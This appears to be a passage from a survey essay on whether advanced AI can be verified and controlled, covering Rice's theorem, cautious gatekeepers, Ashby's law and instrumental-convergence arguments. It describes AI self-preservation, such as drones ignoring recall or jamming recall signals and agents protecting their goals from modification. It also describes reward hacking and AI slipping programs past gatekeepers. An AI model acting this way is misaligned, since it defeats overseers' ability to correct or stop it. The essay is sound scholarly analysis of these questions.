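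This proof is valid for programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any computation, as a universal Turing machine can. They infer that checking the machine would mean checking every possible program.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, disputes this inference. It argues that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, even if it is better than people at everything they do, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A system can be able to run any program without being liable to do so. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that we would hardly call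 such a man unpredictable in principle, since he has reasons for the calculations he chooses to do.

The reply does not fully solve the problem, because an AI that constantly writes and runs its own code will produce programs that nobody listed in advance. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are very hard to foresee in practice.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

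In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result, now called Rice's theorem, that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program does rather than how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program computes n + 1 from n. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives a more practical example of an undecidable property, whether an AI agent will stay within its refund limit. By contrast, a procedure can determine whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines, because that depends only on the program's text.

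*The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that Rice's theorem covers almost every AI agent in use, because people write agents in languages such as Python that can express any computation. Anyone who lets an agent write any code and tries to govern it by analysing that code beforehand is attempting something Rice proved impossible.

Every checker fails on some program, either by giving the wrong answer or by never answering, but no single program makes every checker fail, at least when the question has a yes-or-no answer. If one checker always answers "safe" and another always answers "unsafe", one of them is right about any given program, though it is hard to know which. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet we have a proof of Pythagoras' theorem.

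It can still be impossible for anyone today to tell whether an individual program is safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the program never opens the safe, but mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1742. Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps, which took it past the number two million, and the safe stayed shut, but this doesn't prove that it would stay shut at the next even number.

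But a gatekeeper can refuse to run any program it cannot prove safe. It will reject some harmless programs, but it never has to admit a harmful one. The theorems rule out a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict and never makes a mistake in either direction. Alfonseca and colleagues build this demand into their definition of containment, which requires the controller to stop harmful actions and allow all others. Someone who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe can give up the requirement to allow every harmless action.

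Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. This seems to weaken their title's claim considerably, at least if the rate can fall fast enough to keep the risk from adding up over the years. In an earlier version of the article, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), they observe that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. People open apps anyway, with good reason. They doubt that the same practical confidence would extend to superintelligence, but they say that computability theory cannot settle that question.

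### Gatekeepers that refuse when in doubt

Engineers already use cautious gatekeepers of this sort. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) cites the type systems of programming languages, which restrict how people may write a program so that a compiler can guarantee some of its properties in advance. Pérez-Acle lists several more. eBPF, which adds small programs to the core of an operating system, has a verifier that admits only programs it can prove safe. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, limits the computation in each transaction. "Proof-carrying code" requires whoever submits a program to supply a proof that it is safe.

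With the last method, a fairly simple checker could examine work by a much more intelligent author without having to trust it, because checking a proof is routine even when finding it takes enormous ingenuity. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), whose title suggests skepticism about such methods, grants that the computational limits do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

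Another option is to restrict the effects a program can have instead of predicting what it will do. Nobody can determine from an arbitrary agent's code whether it will exceed its daily refund limit, but a payment system can enforce the limit by rejecting any refund that would push the day's total over it. Keeping that total is ordinary bookkeeping, and it prevents the agent from getting around the limit by issuing a thousand small refunds.

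Pérez-Acle proves that a checker can detect every violation of some rules without being able to confirm every case of compliance. If the rule is "never open the safe", watching a program will catch any violation, but no amount of watching will confirm that every safe program is safe. If the rule is instead "give every customer an answer eventually", a checker cannot reliably confirm either compliance or violation, because a customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow. He recommends writing rules so that a program shows compliance by doing something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts.

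A cautious gatekeeper is also less useful. Pérez-Acle shows that any set of rules that never clears a forbidden program must also fail to clear some permitted program about as long as the rules themselves. He also tried to measure how often the problem arises in ordinary cases. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, about 1.6 per cent broke the rule against opening the safe, and watching for 128 steps caught every violation he knew of. He then wrote programs to defeat particular gatekeepers. Each program contained a copy of the gatekeeper, ran that copy to check itself, and did the opposite of the verdict, as Contrary does. Of the eight gatekeepers, only the one that ran the program for the whole time allowed got the right answer, and the seven that took short cuts failed every time.

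So the obstacle is rare among random programs but certain to arise in programs designed to exploit it. How much this should worry us depends on who writes the programs. The random sample is reassuring about careless code, but not about code from a capable AI that is trying to get something past its gatekeeper.

### Does guaranteed safety scale?

The most direct reply to the impossibility proofs is to build only verifiable systems. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no method can check every possible AI system. They propose starting with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many possible systems whose safety follows from how they are built.

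A standard neural network without loops always stops, because it does a fixed amount of computation on each input. If the input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, so the question is decidable in principle by trying them all. In practice this is infeasible. A message of a hundred characters, at eight bits each, has 800 bits, which gives about 10²⁴⁰ possible messages. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for around 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible inputs.

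Cleverer methods avoid checking every input separately, but there is probably a limit to how much time they can save. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* reports a 2026 result by Agarwal that verifying a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard, even for networks without loops. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method is fast for every network, though particular networks may still be easy to verify. Checking can also be slow when a rule covers only a program's first T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker can always reach the right verdict in this case, but for some programs it must take nearly as long as running all T steps.

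Melo and colleagues therefore offer a guarantee that is easier to achieve. A "judge" program inspects each output before the system releases it and replaces anything it rejects with a harmless dummy output. The combined system then provably never releases an output that the judge would reject. The proof is short because it leaves open how to define the judge, which Melo and colleagues say is the main problem in practice. If the outputs are programs, a perfect judge of their consequences would be the harm-checker that cannot exist. Current filters are also far from perfect. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found in 2026 that classifiers meant to catch malicious instructions hidden in an agent's inputs performed little better than chance when attackers manipulated the context.

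Agents cause a further problem because an agent runs a network in a loop, acting and observing until it decides that it has finished. This loop may never end, even though the network stops each time it runs. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a certain number of steps, and they accept that this limits what the agent can do. A later version of their paper is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). "Resolve" is a strong word, since they also say that a decidable question need not be tractable and that halting does not make a system aligned.

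Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but not for a superintelligence, which people would want to use on epidemics, poverty and climate change and whose input would be the state of the world. They may be right that nobody will verify such a system as a whole, but that is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from Rice's theorem. People might also verify certain parts, such as the code that holds the agent's permissions, and leave the rest unproven. A guarantee about permissions would be useful even though it wouldn't ensure that the agent gave good advice on epidemics.

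### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers Melo and colleagues by considering an AI that modifies its own program. He allows that people might verify one fixed, finite system at one moment. But he uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every system that is safe now, whether it will remain safe after its next modification. He concludes that a safety certificate can last only for a system that has stopped changing its behaviour and is therefore, in his terms, narrow rather than general.

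The theorem concerns all systems and all the ways they might modify themselves, so a designer can again avoid the problem by restricting how a particular system can change. Suppose a drone can rewrite its flight software however it likes, but a separate circuit that the software cannot alter cuts the motors above 120 metres. However much its behaviour changes, the drone will never climb under power above that height. Another system might be allowed to install a modification only with a proof that some property survives. Gumbau Mezquita would answer that such devices sacrifice generality, and he discusses proof-carrying code as an example. He is right in the mathematical sense, since such a system cannot turn into just any program, but no theorem settles whether it would be too narrow to do the work people want.

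He also argues that a supervisor AI cannot solve the problem, because anything able to audit a general AI must itself be general and would need its own supervisor. This argument is somewhat convincing for a supervisor that has to understand everything the first AI does, but much less so for a proof-checker or the circuit in the drone, which each do only one job.

Two papers draw on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproven. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) uses it to derive limits on how reliably an AI system can process acceptable prompts and block undesirable ones. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) goes further and claims that any sufficiently advanced AI "will inherently explore behaviours outside predictable constraints".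 It recommends accepting this and letting AIs with different goals compete. The claim about behaviour doesn't follow from incompleteness, because a system may always stay within its limits even if nobody can prove that it will.

### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the broadest case for uncontrollability. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that people can fully control a program that only plays noughts and crosses. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between "impossible" in the sense of a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "impossible" in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy says he is aiming for the mathematical proof.

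He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car takes the words almost literally and stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
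- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym, because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

His thesis is that none of the four can provide both safety and control with complete certainty.

He argues against explicit control with a paradox in the style of "This sentence is false". Suppose an AI is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required. He says the AI is out of control either way.

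Even if the order really is paradoxical and does not just mean "disobey my other orders", the argument proves only that no agent can carry out every order that people can put into words. This is as true of a waiter as of a superintelligence, and it does not stop waiters from serving customers. It also has little to do with control in the sense of reliably bringing something into the states one wants. No state of the car would count as carrying out the order, so the car is not failing to do anything the passenger asked for, and she can still tell it to stop.

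Yampolskiy's better objection to explicit control is that literal obedience is dangerous. Orders are ambiguous, they can conflict, and the person giving them may be malicious. These observations about people and language are plausible, but they are not proofs.

Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control concerns Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yampolskiy calls present humanity H₀ and the much-improved version H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀. He says that if the AI serves the wishes of H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀, then H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀ is in control instead of us. In his view, the AI would have to force those values on us or replace us with people who already held them. He adds that an ideal adviser must have values different from ours, because one with the same values would not be very useful.

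That addition is a mistake. A good doctor wants the patient to get better, just as the patient does, and is useful because she knows more about medicine. An AI could likewise share people's values and be useful for its knowledge. The worry about H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀ is more serious, but it depends on how far the improved wishes would differ from present ones and on whether the AI could ask before acting. Both are matters of design and fact. The definition does imply that the passenger on the way to the gym isn't in control of the car, because nobody asked her.

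Implicit and aligned control get much less attention, though most people would choose one of them. Yampolskiy describes them as intermediate points between explicit and delegated control, and concludes that each trades some safety for some control without guaranteeing either. But an intermediate form of control can avoid the faults of both extremes. The car that pulls over on the hard shoulder does what the passenger asked and is much safer than the one that stops in the fast lane. It may sometimes misjudge what she meant, so she can't be completely certain it will do what she wants, just as she can't be with a taxi driver.

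He also argues that if malicious users can control an AI, it is unsafe, and if they can't, the rest of us have lost our freedom to use it as we see fit. This seems to assume that either everybody or nobody can have control, but a car key lets the owner control the car without giving control to a thief.

### Unpredictable and unexplainable machines

Popular accounts of Yampolskiy's view rely less on the paradox than on the claim that people cannot understand or predict advanced AI. In a Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt summarises a 2022 paper in which Yampolskiy found that we cannot understand how present AI systems work or predict what they will do. Hunt infers that there can be no solution for smarter systems.

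The inference generalizes from present systems to future ones and relies on the added assumption that more intelligent machines are harder to understand. Both are reasonable guesses. Nobody can explain in detail why a large neural network gives one answer rather than another, and its successors will probably be more complicated. But tools for studying networks may improve, and designers can choose architectures that are easier to understand, so "never" is too strong a conclusion.

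A tighter argument for unpredictability is that you cannot always predict a better chess player's moves, because if you could, you would be able to make the same moves and play just as well. This is close to a proof, given a few assumptions about time and memory. However, it concerns predicting exact moves, which control seldom requires. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature by measuring it and responding, without predicting the weather. Such feedback can partly replace prediction, but only if the machine's owner can measure what matters and has time to respond. A sufficiently fast or secretive machine might prevent both.

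Even Yampolskiy doesn't think safety research is pointless. Hunt reports him as saying it might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1 per cent to perhaps 2 per cent, though these figures are a personal estimate, not derived from a theorem. Hunt argues that a superintelligence would exploit even a small gap in a merely probabilistic solution. Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect, but that some things are "good enough" and others are not. Hunt's point deserves an answer, because a low failure rate offers little protection against an adversary that can search for the failures. But he assumes that the machine would look for gaps, which needs to be supported by an argument about its goals.

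Yampolskiy supports his case with impossibility results from many fields, and says that a solution to the control problem would imply that several of them are wrong. That follows only if controlling an AI requires doing exactly what one of those results proves impossible. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that can correctly judge the behavior of every possible program, but a gatekeeper that rejects any program it can't verify doesn't need one. The results he takes from cybernetics are more plausibly about control itself.

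### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, used "variety" to mean the number of distinct states that something can take. His law of requisite variety limits how far a regulator can hold outcomes steady when disturbances vary. In its simplest form, the number of possible outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses:

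outcomes ≥ disturbances ÷ responses

The law applies when, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, at least one response must be used for 4 or more disturbances. Those disturbances lead to at least 4 different outcomes, so no strategy can reduce the number of possible outcomes below 4.

Suppose a river reaches a sluice gate each morning at one of 12 heights, numbered 1 to 12. The gate has three settings, which lower the water by 0, 4 or 8. By choosing the right setting, the gate's keeper can always bring the water to a height of 1, 2, 3 or 4, but no strategy can narrow the range further. To hold the water at one height, he would need 12 settings.

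People who apply this to AI argue that a superintelligence could do far more things than its human controllers could respond to, so some outcomes must be beyond their control. This is surely correct if all outcomes count. But suppose the keeper only cares whether the fields flood, which happens above 4. The four heights that he cannot tell apart in advance are then all the same to him, and three settings give him complete control of flooding. The assumption behind the simple formula no longer holds, because different disturbances now lead to the same outcome for his purposes. Similarly, people need enough variety to keep an AI from the outcomes they want to avoid, but they don't need to match its variety in everything else.

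He could even manage with one setting. If he always lowered the water by 8, the fields would never flood, but on most mornings they would get no water. Turning an AI off similarly deals with many disturbances at once, but it also stops the AI from doing what it was meant to do.

Chin and colleagues include requisite variety among their conditions for control, and observe that a controller can lack variety in time and space as well as in strength. For example, a keeper with a strong floodgate can still lose the fields if the flood arrives before he wakes up or comes down another stream.

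Yampolskiy also relies on the good regulator theorem, which Ashby proved with Roger Conant. It states that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and so cannot control it. However, the theorem concerns only the best possible regulators, and a regulator can be useful without being one of them. The theorem also uses "model" in a weak sense. A table that matches each height of a river to a gate setting counts as a model, though it includes nothing about rainfall or the shape of the valley. People would have to model only the part of an AI's behaviour that affects the outcomes they care about, though that could still be more than they can manage.

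Yampolskiy quotes a passage in which Ashby proves that a very common kind of control can never be perfect. A thermostat detects a draught only after the room has cooled a little. If it held the temperature exactly constant, it would receive no information about disturbances and couldn't respond to them. All regulators that work by correcting errors have this limit, but they still work well enough to heat houses. A proof that perfect control is impossible therefore doesn't show that adequate control is impossible. Ashby compared his law with the conservation of energy, which at first seemed only to rule out perpetual motion but later proved very useful to engineers.

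The sluice keeper knows all 12 of the river's heights, and the river isn't trying to flood him. An AI's controllers may not have these advantages. If an AI had a reason to bring about an outcome that people wanted to prevent, it could look for a disturbance they hadn't listed, and they would need a response to that one too. Ashby's law gives the number of responses they would need once the list is complete, but it can't be used to determine whether an AI would have a reason to cause such an outcome.

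## Would an AI resist control whatever its goal?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for very different final goals. For example, a delivery drone whose only goal is to drop its parcel at the right door has a reason to ignore the recall button, because it can't deliver the parcel if it is recalled. It would have this reason even if it had no desire for freedom, and so would a drone whose goal was to photograph rooftops. If the thesis is true, AIs with very different goals would have a reason to get around their controllers.

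In *The Basic AI Drives*, an early and influential statement of the thesis, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and protect their goals from modification. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012) argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list of these things resembles Omohundro's and adds better technology.

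Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine might want only to make paper clips or, as Gallow suggests in *Instrumental Divergence*, to dance the Macarena. If the thesis is true, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee decent goals. But the thesis is only about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend it in that modest form and then use it as if it showed that hostile goals were likely.

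### Why an agent would protect its present goals

Changing a machine's goals is one of the main ways to correct it, so this item on the list matters a great deal for control. The reasoning behind it is the finality argument, which Totschnig rejects. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) applies the argument to tampering: a machine built to make paper clips has a reason to stop engineers who try to make it want as few paper clips as possible.

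Gallow describes one odd exception, an agent with two buttons that wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one changes it back, so the agent can't act on its goal without losing it.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject this reasoning altogether. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. This seems right about an agent that simply stops wanting something, but less convincing about one that expects engineers to change its goal. If it wants there to be a large number of paper clips next year, then stopping the engineers today is a means to a goal it still has. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page similarly replies that developers may well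 build AIs that judge the future by their present values, since humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Saying that "most" goals favour staying in operation requires a way to count goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) supplied one using a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the training of systems by reward. The model has a finite set of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A goal assigns a reward to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

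Suppose an agent starts at a fork. One branch leads to being switched off for good. The other leads to a second fork, where the agent chooses among three places, A, B and C, and stays for ever in the one it picks. If it cares about its average reward over an endless future, only the final state counts, and it will head for the one with the highest reward. Now draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each final state is equally likely to come out highest. "Off" is therefore best for a quarter of goals, and the other three quarters favour avoiding the switch. If there are n places instead of three, the share of goals that favour avoiding it is

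n / (n + 1)

which is just over 99 per cent for a hundred places.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't require independent draws. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the 4 in six of these, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. Their theorem covers every possible assignment of rewards, including ones with ties. As long as the agent has somewhere else to stay, at least as many reshufflings of the rewards favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up in any one given state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most goals favour not being eaten by a ghost, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's own score, because a living player can reach thousands of different lasting patterns of play while a dead one is stuck with the "game over" screen.

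They also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

power of s = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The average is over possible goals. V*(s) is the most reward the agent can earn starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values reward at the next step compared with reward now. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2. The second fork has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random draws.

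Optimal agents don't always seek power in this sense, so it isn't true by definition that they do. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the route to the less powerful state is optimal for two thirds of goals. The more powerful state gives access to everything the other does and one thing more, but going through it is a detour for most goals.

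The theorem about shutdown assumes that the agent behaves optimally. Turner and colleagues concede that learned policies rarely do, though a chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to them. The theorem also assumes that the agent faces a fixed, finite set of states and always knows which one it is in, but in most real tasks an agent can observe only part of the state. Finally, it assumes that the agent is patient. An agent that cared only about the next moment would compare being off with standing at the second fork, and if its rewards were random, it would be equally likely to prefer either.

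The most questionable assumption is that every reshuffling of a goal counts equally, because developers don't choose rewards at random. They reward behaviour they find useful, test the result and train again. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that it may still be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

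### What follows from random desires

Gallow separates the claim that having something would be useful to an agent from the claim that pursuing it would be rational, which Bostrom's definition conflates. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would just delay the milk by stopping to gather resources. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks the argument also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

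To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. He assumes that we should expect her to like every outcome equally well on average, that she is as likely to like an outcome more than expected as less, and that how much she likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes another. He then proves that in any one-off decision, she is as likely to prefer act A to act B as B to A, even if A is "acquire resources" and B is "accept shutdown".

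Gallow's proof about pairs of acts is compatible with the three-quarters figure in the example with two forks. "Off" is better than A for half of all goals, and the same holds when it is compared with B or C. But "off" is the best of the four for only a quarter of goals, because it has to beat all three rivals at once, and an agent that goes on to the second fork can pick whichever rival is best. So defenders can accept the proof and keep their conclusion. When Gallow turns to decisions in several stages, he himself finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, as well as one towards keeping one's present desires.

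He also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, our uncertainty about how highly she will value an act is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of the act's possible results. An act with one certain result scores 1, and an act with four equally likely results scores 1/2. The higher the score, the likelier the act is to be either her favourite or her least favourite. She only ever picks her favourite, so predictable acts have an advantage.

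This bias could easily count against survival, since a novel and disruptive agent may leave more to chance by staying alive than by ending its life. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. He also invited critics of his probability distribution over desires to say which one they would use instead. That seems fair, since any claim about what "most" goals favour depends on such a distribution.

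Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that catastrophe is the default outcome. He also proves that if Sia can care about which act she performs as well as its consequences, her chance of choosing any given act in a one-off decision among n acts is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If she has three options and one is to accept shutdown, she has at least a one in four chance of accepting it, so random desires don't make resistance certain in such a decision.

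### Power as a wider choice

Tarsney thinks there is something right about convergence and tries to state it without the special assumptions of reinforcement learning. In his framework, an agent's position determines which "lotteries" it can choose from. Each lottery assigns probabilities to the possible final outcomes, and an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Like Gallow, he assumes that we know almost nothing about the agent's goal, except that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

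Suppose an agent can do everything in position X that it could do in position Y, and something more. An agent with a random goal is then more likely than not to choose X, because X is never worse for its goal and is better for some goals. Staying on seems to fit this description, because an agent that is still on can either do nothing, as it would if switched off, or act.

Now suppose that X extends the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might. Whatever the agent wants, it can then shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Tarsney proves that the agent will choose X with probability 1, even if doing so carries some sufficiently small risk of a bad outcome.

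Real choices rarely fit either description, because each option usually closes off something that another would leave open. So Tarsney also tries a looser definition of power, based on how much an agent can do, regardless of which things it can do. Under this definition, option X gives more power than option Y if X's range contains a copy of Y's with the outcomes relabelled, plus something more. An agent with a random goal is then at least as likely to choose X as Y, but not necessarily more likely.

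His counterexample has three outcomes. Going up gives the agent a lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of getting the first, second and third. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down gives more power on the looser definition, since one of its lotteries is a relabelled copy of the lottery from going up and the other is extra. But the chance of the third outcome is always 1/6, so an agent should go up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second to the first. A random agent is therefore equally likely to do either. The extra lottery makes going down better for agents that would have gone down anyway, but it doesn't change any agent's choice between up and down.

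Tarsney concludes that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals, so although there is some truth in instrumental convergence, it may not help much with predicting behaviour. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent in that position could do nearly everything that the alternatives would allow.

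His point about survival assumes that a drone that ignores a recall signal and then does nothing gets the same result as one that obeys. This idealisation matters for control. The results differ slightly, because the dispatcher now has a drone that disobeyed her. If the drone cares about that, obeying offers something it can't get by staying on and doing nothing. Gallow's framework allows for such preferences from the start, which is partly why his results are less favourable to the thesis.

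### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that the leading arguments justify fears of catastrophe. Like Gallow, he distinguishes between what would help an agent and what it would pursue. He adds that the argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may seek power without destroying every competitor, but they add that the exact strength of convergence arguments is still under investigation.

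Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense. Thorstad objects that a result about avoiding shutdown explains why a machine that aimed to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would have that aim. This is a good objection to the argument for catastrophe, but it is much less effective against the claim that AI would escape control, because a drone that jams its own recall signal is beyond its dispatcher's control even if its only goal is to deliver parcels.

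Another of his objections is stronger. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If ten such states replace "off" in the example with two forks, ten of the 13 final states are in Dreamland, so ten thirteenths of random goals favour going there. If agents really would go there, engineers have an easy way to retire an unruly AI. But if agents would recognise that counting sheep in ten ways is much the same as being off, the number of states on each branch was never a good guide to what they would do.

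Defenders of the theorem could answer that most goals concern the world outside the machine, which the choice between A, B and C affects but the ten dreams do not. This is plausible and would restore the original count, but it assumes something about what agents want, and the theorem was supposed to work without such an assumption.

Thorstad also doubts that reshuffled goals are relevant to how an actual agent behaves. He gives the example that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, the vast majority of reshufflings would favour a crime. But his values aren't just a matter of luck, and lengthening the list of crimes doesn't make him much more likely to commit one. He thinks the same would be true of a superintelligence with a decent capacity for moral learning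 and reasonably good training data.

How reassuring this is depends on how well training instils values, and Thorstad discusses cases in which training went wrong. Developers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests wherever keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

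A model's answers about an imaginary case are weak evidence of what it would do with real tools and a real task. Tarsney gives a more cautious version of the defenders' argument. If agents tend to seek power by default, and intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, it will be hard to be very confident before deployment that training has removed that tendency from a particular agent. This argument also assumes that alignment is difficult, and he says it is still unclear whether it will be.

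### One sense of intelligence or two

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a problem with combining the orthogonality thesis and the claim that people would lose control. As they describe it, the standard argument has two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The argument concludes that AI threatens the existence of humanity. They find that the first premise requires "general" intelligence and the second requires "instrumental" intelligence. A machine that only found good means within a fixed task would be unlikely to take over the world, because it would have to look beyond the task to do so. A machine that could look beyond its task could presumably also examine its own goal and question whether, for example, making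 paper clips matters. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the argument is invalid, as is the argument from autonomy if "autonomous" changes its meaning partway through.

Defenders can reply that general intelligence is enough for both premises, because a machine that examines its goal may still keep it if the goal meets all the standards the machine applies. To rule this out, Müller and Cannon would have to show that sufficiently intelligent reflection leads an agent away from dangerous goals. That is as contested as Totschnig's claim that a general AI would revise its goals to fit the values it recognised.

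Even if reflection led a machine to give up making paper clips because it saw they were pointless, that wouldn't keep people in control. The machine would be choosing its own ends, and it might find its owner's ends pointless too. The argument being criticised also can't prove that control will fail, because its first premise assumes that it will.

### A tendency, a default or a certainty

Nobody in this dispute has shown that resistance is certain. Omohundro didn't claim it was; he described his drives as tendencies that designers can counteract. In the example with two forks, a quarter of random goals are best served by being off, and an engineer could deliberately choose one of those. She might try to build a machine that ranks being off above everything else whenever its dispatcher asks. Such a machine might be hard to build or not very useful, but the description is coherent, so resistance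 isn't logically necessary. Showing that capable systems are certain to resist in practice would require evidence that no kind of training could produce one like that.

The claim that resistance is the default is harder to assess, because "default" can mean what happens if someone picks goals blindly or if a company trains a system in the ordinary way, without special care. The theorems are about blind choice. As Gallow says, finding out how dangerous real systems are takes careful empirical work.

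The weaker claim, that AIs tend to resist control, holds even if we set aside randomly chosen goals. Developers want machines that do useful tasks, and a machine can do almost none of them while it is switched off. The drone's reason to stay in the air comes from the delivery goal its developers deliberately gave it. The critics are right that this reason may be weak. The drone will resist only if it can foresee the recall and act to avoid it, and if no other goal, such as following the dispatcher's orders, matters more to it. Training can make obedience matter more, but developers who mostly rewarded the drone for completed deliveries and seldom tested it with a recall would have little reason to expect that it does.

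## Can the less capable party keep control of the more capable one indefinitely?

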